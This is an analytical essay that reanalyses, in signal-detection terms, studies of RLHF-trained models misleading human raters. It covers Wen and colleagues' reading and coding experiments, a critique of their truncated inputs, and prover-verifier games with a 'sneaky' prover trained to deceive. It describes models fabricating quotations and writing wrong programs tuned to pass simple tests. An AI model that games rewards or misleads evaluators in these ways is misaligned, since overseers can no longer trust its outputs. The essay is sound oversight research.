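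If the reported F applied to all wrong answers, approval should have risen by about 8 points under the task-specific reward and 16 points under the general one. The reported rises are smaller, at 6.0 and 9.4 points. Changing p by a few points does not close the gap under the general reward. The most likely explanation is that raters treated wrong answers differently on the questions where only one model was wrong.

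A second estimate therefore starts from the same "before" rates but uses the changes in approval and error to calculate the "after" rates. The share of all answers that are correct and approved by raters changes by ½(Δa − Δe + Δp), and the share that are wrong and approved changes by ½(Δa + Δe − Δp). For the task-specific reward, these changes are −5.8 and +11.8 points, which put H at 46.0% and F at 63.0% after training.

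| Reward | Stage and method | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | Before | 55% | 41% | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Task-specific | After, from reported F | 48% | 65% | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| Task-specific | After, from change in approval | 46% | 63% | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| General | Before | 65% | 47% | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| General | After, from reported F | 74% | 70% | 0.11 | −0.58 |
| General | After, from change in approval | 67% | 64% | 0.10 | −0.40 |

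The two methods give nearly the same d′ because about half the answers were correct, which means the error rate alone determines the difference between H and F. They give different values of c, especially for the general reward. The paper plots the absolute approval rates but does not state them in its text. Those rates would narrow the range for c but barely change d′.

The results don't depend much on the assumed correctness either. If p after task-specific training were 45% or 60% instead of 50%, the first method would give a d′ of −0.40 or −0.49.

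### The task-specific reward: lost discrimination

Under the task-specific reward, raters approved more wrong answers (F rose by more than 20 points) and fewer correct ones (H fell by 7 to 9 points). A lower threshold alone would have raised both rates. If the raters had kept their original d′ of 0.36 and become lenient enough to approve 65% of wrong answers, they would also have approved about 77% of correct ones, and their error rate would have been about 44% instead of the observed 58.5%.

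The number of judgements behind these rates is not entirely clear, but the 150 hours of rating that Wen and colleagues report for the whole project would allow roughly one judgement per output. With about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from each model, the standard error of the change in d′ is about 0.25, so the drop of 0.8 is around three standard errors. The fall in H is only about one standard error and might be chance, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because d′ would still have dropped by about 0.6 if H had stayed at 55%.

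After training, d′ was −0.44, so raters sided with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Shown one right and one wrong answer, raters with this d′ would prefer the right one 38% of the time, compared with 60% before training. By the usual formula, d′ is about 2.4 standard errors below zero, but that formula understates the uncertainty, so it would be safer to conclude that discrimination disappeared than that it reversed.

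Averaging over raters with different thresholds can shrink a pooled d′ but can't make it negative, so it isn't a good explanation here. Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models and found that it rose for 71% of raters (p = 0.003), so the result didn't come from just a few gullible people.

They also considered whether raters had stopped trying. On average, raters used the full three minutes for both models' answers. But three minutes was the limit, so the equal times are weak evidence about effort. A rater who searched the passage for evidence and one who reread the argument would have the same recorded time.

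### The general reward: more agreement and less discrimination

Under the general reward, the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) both rose, but F rose much more. The criterion c fell by between 0.25 and 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.13, so a shift toward leniency is fairly well supported. The estimated d′ fell from 0.46 to about 0.10, but the standard error of that change is twice as large, so the drop is only about 1.4 standard errors.

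Two other results suggest that the loss of discrimination is real. If raters had kept a d′ of 0.46 and only become more lenient, their error rate would have risen from about 41% to 42% or 43%, but it rose to 48.2%. Wen and colleagues also found that 76% of raters made more errors on the trained model's answers, again with a p-value of 0.003. Since leniency would explain so little of the increase, a reliable rise in errors implies a loss of discrimination.

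The p-value is hard to reconcile with the published averages, though. With 35 raters and 250 judgements per model, each rater would have judged about seven answers per model. Chance variation in so few judgements should give the average increase a standard error of about 4.4 points, so an increase of 7.4 points would have a p-value near 0.1. (The same calculation for the task-specific reward gives roughly 0.001, close to the reported value.) Perhaps some answers had several judgements, or the increase was larger in the raw sample than after reweighting. In either case, the p-value may not apply to the 7.4-point increase.

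Unequal variances would not make a pure leniency explanation plausible. For a threshold shift alone to explain the rates before and after training, apparent quality would have to vary at least 2.3 times as much among correct answers as among wrong ones, or about 6 times as much by the second method. Chance could have exaggerated these ratios, but even a ratio of 2 seems large when the same model produced both kinds of answer without information about which were correct.

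So the task-specific result is mainly lost sensitivity, and the general result is probably a mixture of a fall in d′ and a shift in c, with better evidence for the shift. These estimates are noisy. Both runs started from the same model, but raters approved 41.0% of its wrong answers in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. The comparisons used different samples of questions, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

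The reweighting could widen all of these margins. For example, if the two models were both right or both wrong on only half of all questions, the 50 questions that only one model answered correctly would need half the total weight, and the standard errors of the reweighted rates would grow by about a quarter.

### Was the shift in c a change in the raters?

Correctness had stayed near 50%, so the raters had no good reason to approve more of the trained model's answers. Wen and colleagues had each rater judge answers from both models without saying which was which. If raters saw both models' answers over the same period, a general drop in standards should have benefited both models. Raters could still have recognised the trained model's style, but given this design, the likelier explanation is that its arguments became more persuasive.

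The treatment of "not sure" complicates this, because it makes a fall in uncertainty look the same as a leniency shift. Suppose that the initial model's muddled arguments left many raters undecided and the trained model's clearer ones led them to choose. Some of them would now agree with the model, so both H and F would rise even if nobody who already had an opinion changed it.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the correct answer. People judged its answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and F rose much less than it had under the learned rewards. But because nothing rewarded the explanations, they were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make wrong answers more persuasive. Raters of this model may not have been better at telling right from wrong,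 however, because a rise in "not sure" responses lowers H as well as F.

### Half an ROC curve

The five confidence levels could have resolved several of these questions. Wen and colleagues report that after training, raters assigned 100% confidence to more wrong answers. Like F, this increase alone can't show whether raters lost discrimination or became more lenient.

Cutting the confidence scale at each level in turn, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did with ratings of news, would give four values of F. An ROC curve also needs the four matching values of H, but the paper presents the confidence distribution only for wrong answers, so the curve can't be plotted.

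With both halves, an analyst could replace d′ with da and check whether counting "not sure" as approval changes the result. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence labels as true probabilities, but an ROC curve only requires that higher confidence means a stronger impression that the answer is right.

An even simpler addition would be H for the questions that both models got right. The study had already set aside equal numbers of questions that both models got right and that both got wrong, so H and F would come from samples matched in the same way, whereas the estimates above have to combine matched and reweighted figures.

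### What changed in the arguments

Wen and colleagues read the arguments and the raters' comments to find out why the trained models' wrong answers were more convincing. Both the initial and trained models made up evidence, but the initial model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The initial model also contradicted itself, in one case by arguing for A and then concluding B. The trained models' arguments were more consistent, and their logical errors were subtler.

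On a question about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, both models chose the wrong answer, that it could increase publishers' funds. The initial model gave general reasoning about the savings from open access. The trained model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. That estimate didn't show that publishers would receive more money, but the rater wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

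These examples explain how F could rise, but they all involve wrong answers, and the effect on d′ also depends on the arguments for correct answers. If the initial model contradicted itself mainly when it was wrong, the contradictions helped raters spot wrong answers, and removing them would reduce d′. If it contradicted itself just as often when it was right, removing the contradictions would make all its answers more convincing and lower c instead.

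### The dispute over the training

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this experiment and started by rerunning its code. They reproduced the reported pattern under the general reward, in which the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. They then noticed that about 98% of their trained models' answers were the same letter. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released also answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

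They traced this to the passages the models received, which the code had cut to fit a limit of 482 tokens. The full passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened ones in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not contain enough information to determine the answer. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge of this, since it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly from the full passages.

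The model therefore mostly has to guess. If it answered correctly whenever the shortened passage allowed and guessed otherwise, it would be right only about 56% of the time, ignoring any clues in the wording of the questions. This fits the observed accuracy of 50% to 52%.

The reward models had even less information. During training, both scored the question, options and argument without any of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct. The task-specific reward model had also learned from people's verdicts without the passage.

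Chandna and colleagues call these major bugs and criticize the original paper for never mentioning them. An appendix table in that paper does list the reward models' inputs without a passage. But the table also omits the passage from the answering model's inputs, though that model saw part of it, so a reader could easily assume the table left the passage out of both for brevity.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version of the experiment under the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model, which required switching to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that accepts much longer texts. They also had the answering model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish verified quotations from unverified ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it went from about 52%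 to 50%.

To find out which change mattered, they kept the newer model and instructions but left out the missing information again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that no longer happened. This doesn't fit their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original run, because the hacking went away while the information was still missing.

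Chandna and colleagues' definition also differs from the original paper's. Wen and colleagues were concerned with approval rising without a matching improvement in correctness, which can happen even if correctness doesn't fall. A model whose reward increases while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to persuade. Only human judgements could show whether it is, and Chandna and colleagues did not collect any. They also did not rerun the training with the task-specific reward, which produced the clearest loss of discrimination, though they argue that it should have the same problems.

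The version of the critique posted on an online forum includes a reply from the original researchers, who describe the experiment as a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case for studying a problem. They say they designed the flaws in the reward models but not the effect on people, because they never instructed the model to deceive human evaluators or directly rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage from the reward models because people with limited time can't check a long document either. They add that popular training software commonly shortens the input, and that many companies lack the computing power that the largest laboratories have for long texts.

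The argument about limited time partly holds for the reward models, but they were more limited than the people in the study. The raters had the passage and, before the answering model was trained, did somewhat better than chance with it. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier debate research the reply cites, judges who could not read the whole story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The argument also does not apply to the cut to the answering model's own passage, which has nothing to do with the limits of human supervision and removed the model's main way of earning approval honestly.

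Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward deception. One of them, Micah Carroll, also co-wrote *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which examines how training on users' ratings can encourage manipulation of the users vulnerable to it. They object that the reading-comprehension experiment doesn't show how often paid annotators' feedback rewards deception in an ordinary training process.

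### What an uninformed model does to d′

The critique changes the likely explanation for the fall in the raters' d′, because a model that lacks the information to determine the answer has to argue in much the same way whether it is right or wrong. The measured fall is still valid whatever went wrong in training, because the raters judged real outputs and their judgments were scored against a reliable answer key.

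Suppose that raters combine what they find in the passage with how convincing the argument is. If the model is guessing, the quality of its argument is unrelated to the truth. Making all the arguments more convincing on average lowers c. Variation in how convincing they are adds noise to the raters' impressions, which pushes d′ towards zero. If the passage alone would give raters a d′ of D, and the arguments add noise with a standard deviation of s times the raters' own, then:

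d′ = D / √(1 + s²)

A fall from 0.46 to 0.10 would require an s of about 4.5, which seems too large for noise alone. However, the estimate of 0.10 is imprecise. If the true value were one standard error higher, an s of about 1.2 would be enough. Raters may also have looked at the passage less once the arguments seemed to quote the relevant parts, which would reduce D itself.

Guessing by the model can also lower H. A model that guesses the right answer without seeing the evidence may still support it with an invented quotation. A careful rater who searches the passage and doesn't find the quotation may then reject a correct answer. If the model had seen the evidence, the same check would help the rater tell right answers from wrong ones.

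None of this fully explains the change, because the initial model was also guessing, with an accuracy of only about 52%, yet raters had a d′ of 0.36 to 0.46 on its answers. The model's ignorance can explain why its arguments contained so little information about the truth, but training must have given those arguments more influence over the raters. Ignorance alone also shouldn't push d′ below zero, as seems to have happened under the task-specific reward. That would require the arguments for wrong answers to be more persuasive than those for right ones.

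The model's tendency to argue for the same letter can also distort the measure of leniency. If the model had argued for A and B equally often, a rater's preference for one letter would have mostly cancelled out. If it argued for B nearly every time, as the released initial model did, agreeing with it almost always meant choosing B, so a rater's preference for B would count as leniency. That preference would not affect the comparison much if both models favoured the same letter, but if training switched the favoured letter from B to A, c could shift without any change in how persuasive the arguments were.

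We can't predict H or F for the corrected model from its 72% accuracy. It has read the passage, so it could support its correct answers with real evidence, which might raise d′. It might also have learned to defend its remaining mistakes more persuasively. F could rise in either case, because people have good reason to trust a model that is usually right. With 72% of answers correct and a d′ of only 0.46, the best criterion is about −2.05, and a rater using it would approve 97% of the wrong answers and 99% of the correct ones. A new human study would therefore need to report both H and F, or a justified increase in trust could look like a greater ability to mislead.

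## Programs and maths solutions before and after reward training

In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment, the reward came from running the model's programs, whereas the reading task's reward models could not check whether an answer was true. The raters could also run the programs, and before the model was trained, their d′ was at least twice that of the people who judged reading answers. After the model was trained, their d′ was about two-thirds lower.

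### Ten programmers and a reward of two tests

The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming challenges. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and unit tests (34 on average), which run a program on a given input and check its output. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Their initial model was Deepseek-Coder-7B, an open model for writing code, which they had fine-tuned on the reference solutions.

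The researchers did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used simple tests instead. In a pilot study, people checking programs had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest APPS tests, meaning the two that the most programs from the initial model could pass. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts. So although the paper is about RLHF, people judged the results of this training run but gave no feedback that entered it directly.

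The researchers hired 20 students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, and kept ten after a practice phase. They dropped people whose evaluations read like ChatGPT's, and people who gave a program badly formatted input and then called the program wrong. That error leads to rejecting correct programs, so the screening probably raised the hit rate. The remaining ten had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. As in the reading task, they judged outputs from both models without knowing which was which, and F covers only the problems that both models got wrong.

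### Nearly every extra approval was a mistake

After training, F rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, and the evaluation error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Approval rose by 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed.

The increases in approval and error nearly determine how H changed. For every 100 programs, raters approved about 14 more after training and made about 14 more mistakes. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, the extra approvals must have gone almost entirely to wrong programs.

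To put numbers on this we need p, the share of programs that were correct. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna and colleagues ran the released initial model on APPS and measured an accuracy of 35%, which they describe as similar to the original paper's. With p at 35% throughout, the formulas for changes give:

ΔH = (14.3 − 14.4) / (2 × 0.35) = −0.1 points

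ΔF = (14.3 + 14.4) / (2 × 0.65) = +22.1 points

The starting level of H can be calculated from the error rate, as it was for the reading answers. Raters wrongly approved 19.2% of all programs, so the other 12.1 points of the 31.3% error rate must be correct programs that they rejected. That is about a third of the correct programs, so H was 65.5%.

| Stage and method | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
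| Before | 65.5% | 29.6% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| After, from reported F | 58.4% | 47.9% | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| After, from change in approval | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.35 | −0.22 |

The second row assumes that the reported F holds for all wrong programs. If it did, approval should have risen by only 9.4 points, not 14.3. The most likely reason for the gap is that raters were even more willing to approve the trained model's wrong programs on problems the initial model had solved. Those problems are probably easier, and a failed attempt at an easy problem may be nearly right.

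By either method, d′ falls by about 0.6 or 0.7. Raters with these values of d′, if shown one correct and one wrong program, would have picked the correct one 75% of the time before reward training and 57% to 60% afterwards. The result doesn't depend much on setting p at 35%. By the first method, d′ would fall from 0.91 to 0.29 if p were 30%, and from 0.95 to 0.24 if p were 40%. A small change in p during training wouldn't matter much either. By the second method, if p rose or fell by five points, d′ after training would be between 0.30 and 0.43.

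Sampling error is a bigger worry. With about 100 correct and 100 wrong programs from each model, each judged once, the change in d′ has a standard error of about 0.26, so d′ fell by between 2.3 and 2.6 standard errors. c fell by between 1.2 and 2.2 standard errors.

Greater leniency alone would not have produced these approval rates. With their original d′, raters who approved 48% to 52% of wrong programs would have approved 81% to 84% of correct ones, but the recovered H is at most about 65%. The error rate by itself would have been weak evidence of lost discrimination. Most programs were wrong, so extra approvals were likely to be mistakes anyway, and leniency alone would have raised the error rate from 31% to 38% or 39%, about half of the observed rise. The case for lost discrimination therefore rests on H having stayed the same.

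The estimate of the change in H has a standard error of about 7 points. If H really rose by that much and the rise went undetected by chance, a threshold shift could explain everything only if apparent quality varied about three times as much among correct programs as among wrong ones. If the undetected rise were twice as large, a ratio of 1.4 would be enough. But a ratio above 1 seems unlikely for programs, because wrong ones range from code that fails on the first input to code that fails on one rare case, while correct ones all produce the right output. If wrong programs do vary more, a leniency shift would have raised the computed d′.

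### Why only the wrong programs moved

This matches the invented example in which H stayed at 70%. Correct programs looked as good as before, and wrong ones looked better. By the second method, the wrong programs gained about 0.58 units of apparent quality, enough to explain the whole 0.29 fall in c without any rater becoming more lenient.

The training reward helps explain this pattern. A correct program passes every test, including the two easiest, so the reward never rejected one. Its only errors were false alarms, in which it accepted broken programs. Changing programs that already worked could therefore do little to increase the reward, while getting broken ones through simple tests could increase it a lot. The raters also relied on simple tests.

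Wen and colleagues' examples fit this account. The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests, even when they passed fewer of the full APPS tests than the initial model's programs did. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed at least one of the rater's.

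As a shortcut, raters had also been looking first for lines likely to crash on unusual input. On a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the initial model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and raters spotted this easily. The trained model's program included this check but was still wrong, and its error was no longer where raters looked first.

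Third, the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named blocks that each do one part of the job) and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program). In the example with the 58.3% pass rate, the initial model had put the key step in a function called "check", where raters could find the error. The trained model used nested loops and conditions instead. Wen and colleagues argue that raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, which the model had become good at passing.

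The readability figures cover only incorrect programs, so, like F without H, they leave out the correct ones. If correct programs became just as tangled, raters may have trusted them less, and some extra leniency could have offset this and left H flat. Measuring the readability of correct programs in the same way would help to rule this out. The simpler explanation is that correct programs kept passing raters' tests and incorrect ones began to pass them too, which doesn't require two effects to cancel out.

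Lower effort isn't a good explanation either. Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the initial model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs. This is better evidence against lower effort than the equal times in the reading task.

### Payments that rewarded overconfidence

The programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with 100% confidence and $4 for a correct verdict with 75% confidence. They earned $2 for answering "unsure" or for a wrong verdict with 75% confidence, and $1 for a wrong verdict with 100% confidence.

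A rater who cared only about money would never have used the middle of the scale. Suppose a rater thinks a verdict has a chance q of being right. Full confidence earns 1 + 8q dollars on average, and 75% confidence earns 2 + 2q. Full confidence therefore pays better whenever q exceeds one in six, and one of the two verdicts always has a q of at least one half. Even a rater who is guessing earns an average of $5 with full confidence, $3 with 75% confidence and $2 with "unsure".

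Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the payments to discourage "unsure" answers. This probably distorted H and F little, since approving and rejecting paid the same. It may have helped, because "unsure" counts as a rejection and the programmers had good reason to avoid it. But an ROC curve needs several confidence levels, and raters who responded to the payments would have produced only one usable point.

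The raters evidently did not all follow it. After training, the increase in wrong programs marked correct came mainly at 75% confidence rather than 100%. Wen and colleagues suggest that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program bug-free. If so, the trained model made raters more inclined to approve programs without making them certain. As in the reading task, the paper gives no matching breakdown for correct outputs.

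### What ten raters can establish

The error rate rose for nine of the ten raters, and a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.049. If the average rise was 14.4 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 29, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The count of nine out of ten is slightly stronger evidence of a rise. If training had made no difference, at least nine raters would have moved in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

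A reliable rise in errors doesn't necessarily mean that raters lost discrimination. About half of the programs in the unweighted sample were correct, and the researchers then reweighted the results to match problems in general. The paper doesn't specify whether its t-test used each rater's raw error rate or a reweighted one. If it used raw rates, leniency alone would have added only one or two percentage points, so a reliable rise would mean that raters had become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. If it used reweighted rates, leniency could have accounted for half the rise.

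All ten were also students with Python experience, and only some had done competitive programming. Professional programmers might write harder tests, and a model trained to pass simple tests would be less likely to pass those.

### Cut-off problems and cramped programs

Chandna and colleagues also found length limits in the code for the programming task. The training run cut each prompt off at 384 tokens, which removed the end of the problem in 30% to 35% of cases, and it capped the model's programs at 384 tokens.

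Cutting the prompts probably did much less harm here than cutting the passages did in the reading task. A model that sees only two-thirds of a problem may misunderstand it, but the reward still depended on running its program on two real tests, so a fluent explanation could not make up for wrong output. Raters should also have been able to catch programs based on a truncated problem fairly easily, if they had the full description.

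The cap on output seems the more serious problem, because it could have rewarded short, dense code that raters found hard to follow. If so, the loss of readability came partly from the cap rather than the two-test reward. But the cap wouldn't explain why wrong programs passed more of the raters' tests. In the forum version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these issues accounted for most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

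### Rewarding the full set of tests

Wen and colleagues also trained a model that was rewarded only when its program passed all of a problem's tests, and had people judge its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, and F rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. The raters also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

The run probably used the same length limits, since the researchers present it as a check on their implementation. If so, truncation alone can't have caused the large rise in F, and the two runs would differ mainly in whether a wrong program could earn a reward.

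The paper plots the rates for this model, but the text gives only the direction of change, so we can't calculate d′ and c from it. Approval rose slightly or fell, depending on the task. For programs, a small rise is about what we should expect if the raters hadn't changed. If H and F had stayed at 65.5% and 29.6% while correctness improved from 35% to 45%, approval would have risen by 3.6 points.

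But a program can pass all the tests and still be wrong. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong. That share surely depends on whose programs one checks, but any such program would count as correct in Wen and colleagues' data, and a rater who rightly rejected it would be scored as making an error. F is the safer of the two rates, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong.

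If the 60% figure did apply, truly correct programs would account for only 40 points of the 65.5% hit rate, even if raters approved all of them. The rest would have to come from flawed programs that passed the tests, and raters would have approved at least 42% of those. The recovered d′ is then best read as a measure of how well raters anticipated the APPS test results, and its fall shows that they missed faults the tests exposed.

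Newer work has found the same one-sided error in the tests now used to train code models. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two public benchmarks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The paper set up a preregistered comparison to measure how such gaps affect the training of small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters). It notes that these errors persist in particular tasks and only ever reward wrong code. Wen and colleagues' two-test reward erred in the same direction, although it was weak by design.

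*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) checked 300 code changes that had passed their tests during training and found 87 wrong, 97 correct and 116 that it could not settle. The 29% that were wrong is a share of the approved outputs, whereas F is a share of the wrong ones. The 29% depends on how often the model is right, so it can fall as the model improves even if the tests still pass the same share of wrong changes.

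### Maths solutions under a 45-second limit

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, rewarding true correctness seems to have left people's ability to check the output largely intact, but it did not do so on maths problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but it started solving each problem several times over, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

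In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers excluded four people whose performance they could not distinguish from guessing, and collected 15,983 judgements in all. Contractors judged the initial model's solutions reliably, but they were noticeably slower on the trained model's solutions and made nearly twice as many errors.

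The design was well suited to signal detection. For each model and problem, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution where they could, and each person saw a balanced mix. The paper, however, reports only mean accuracy. On a balanced set, that gives only the difference between H and F. In an invented example where the error rate doubles from 15% to 30%, all of the following are possible:

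| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 15% errors | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 |
| Both kinds harder to judge | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Wrong solutions look better | 85% | 45% | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| Correct solutions look worse | 55% | 15% | 1.16 | 0.46 |
| Raters only become more lenient | 99% | 59% | 2.07 | −1.26 |

On a balanced set, d′ must be at least 2z(accuracy). Here that minimum falls from 2.07 to 1.05, but d′ itself could have stayed the same if the threshold moved far enough. That would take a huge shift, with raters approving almost every correct solution and well over half of the wrong ones. The slower judgements also count against this explanation, since raters who had merely become more lenient would have no reason to take longer. A loss of discrimination is much more likely, although the published numbers are not enough to settle the question or to show which way c moved.

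The direction of c matters because raters may have done worse on the maths by rejecting more of the trained model's correct solutions. Contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the answer key checked only the final answer. A rater who rejected unintelligible working that ended in the right number followed the instructions but was still marked wrong. In that case H would fall and c would rise, the opposite of what happened with the programs, where wrong outputs came to look better. Discrimination would fall in both cases, but people would have let more mistakes through only with the programs.

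Problem selection may have contributed too. The researchers left out problems on which a model's 128 sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. As a model improves, it solves the easy problems every time, so harder ones make up more of the remaining set. Kirchner and colleagues found that raters' accuracy fell most on the problems that the model could not reliably solve. Comparing models on the same problems would show how much of the fall came from how the solutions were written.

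### Training a model to be checkable, and another to deceive

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller "verifier" that learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, but they must actually be correct when it plays the "helpful" role and incorrect when it plays the "sneaky" one. After each round, a fresh verifier trains on the new solutions, so earlier tricks stop working.

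The theory behind this method separates H and F, which the human data combine. A prover is checkable if the verifier accepts all of its correct solutions ("completeness", an H of 100%) and rejects every wrong solution that a similar model could produce ("soundness", an F of 0). Here F is measured on wrong solutions designed to fool the verifier.

Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they did as well as they had on the initial model's solutions, and the prover had improved at maths about half as much as it did when trained for correctness alone. These results come from the main study, which assigned solutions to people at random, so practice is unlikely to explain the contractors' improvement. But this is again a gain in mean accuracy, which on a balanced set could come from better discrimination or from a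 threshold moving closer to the midpoint.

For the sneaky prover, the human evidence comes from an earlier pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit. Accuracy was fairly high but fell over the rounds. Nearly all of a successful sneaky prover's solutions are wrong, so accuracy on them is close to 1 − F, and the fall in accuracy amounts to a rise in F with no H to compare it with. People saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have raised their accuracy and tiredness lowered it, and either could have shifted their threshold. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

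Some independent evidence suggests that the wrong solutions had changed. When GPT-4 scored small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average score rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low. Early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had a single flaw in otherwise sound working, such as an error in turning a sentence into an equation. Such a solution resembles a correct one nearly everywhere, which should raise F without affecting H. Wen and colleagues' programs changed in the same way, but in the maths study the researchers had asked for subtle errors.

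The pilot also included a prover with no assigned role, rewarded only for convincing the verifier. This is the maths experiment closest to ordinary RLHF. People's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but with ten raters and the same design flaws, this is weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same or that the criterion did.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite its reasoning so that people can check it. Kim and Lee (2026) took up this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* and trained a "translator" to rewrite a fixed model's solutions. A translator has to make wrong solutions clear as well as correct ones. If it tidied up wrong solutions without exposing their mistakes, people would approve more wrong solutions as well as more correct ones, and this would look like an improvement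 in a test that used only correct solutions.

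## Model-written critiques of summaries

In the experiments so far, people judged a model's outputs less well after the model was trained. Researchers have also tried to make people better judges by showing them model-written critiques. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) found that people shown these critiques wrote about 50% more critiques of the summaries themselves. They may have noticed more flaws or become more willing to complain, so the result is as ambiguous as a rise in wrong approvals.

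### How the experiment worked

The summaries were "topic-based", meaning each covered one aspect of a text, such as a character's disappearance in a story. The texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. For each question, a model wrote one summary and a hired labeler wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that would be hard to spot.

Six labelers who had not seen the text then checked these summaries. For each summary, one labeler had help and another did not. The labelers had no time limit and had to write as many different critiques as they could. They also rated each summary from 1 to 7 and marked the severity of each flaw.

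Assisted labelers saw up to eight critiques, each with the model's prediction of how helpful it would be. They could adopt a critique with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The model was trained to imitate critiques written by people from the same pool of labelers. It also had to produce critiques when a summary had nothing wrong with it.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
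|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries with at least one critique | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries whose intended flaw was found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Share of critiques of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The margins are one standard error. Saunders and colleagues also describe the gain in intended flaws as 50%, but an increase from 27% to 45% is a gain of two-thirds. The 18-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. They don't state how many summaries they used, but the margins are consistent with about 80 to 100 misleading summaries if the results were independent.

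In an earlier trial, labelers wrote 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. They spent about six minutes per summary in each case. We'd expect this increase if the model was pointing out real flaws, but also if labelers accepted a fixed share of whatever it suggested.

### What a count of flaws leaves out

A labeler who finds the intended flaw has correctly detected a bad output. If we assume that labelers approve a misleading summary whenever they miss its intended flaw, the false-alarm rate F (the share of bad summaries approved) fell from 73% to 55%. Calculating d′ and c also requires the hit rate H, the share of flawless summaries that labelers approve.

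An invented example shows how much depends on H. Suppose unassisted labelers fault 40% of flawed summaries and 20% of flawless ones. With help, they fault 60% of the flawed ones, a relative gain of 50%.

| | Flawed summaries faulted | Flawless summaries faulted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| With help, better discrimination only | 60% | 8.9% | 1.60 | −0.55 |
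| With help, some of both | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| With help, stricter criterion only | 60% | 36.9% | 0.59 | −0.04 |

A study that tested only flawed summaries would report the same 50% gain in every assisted row.

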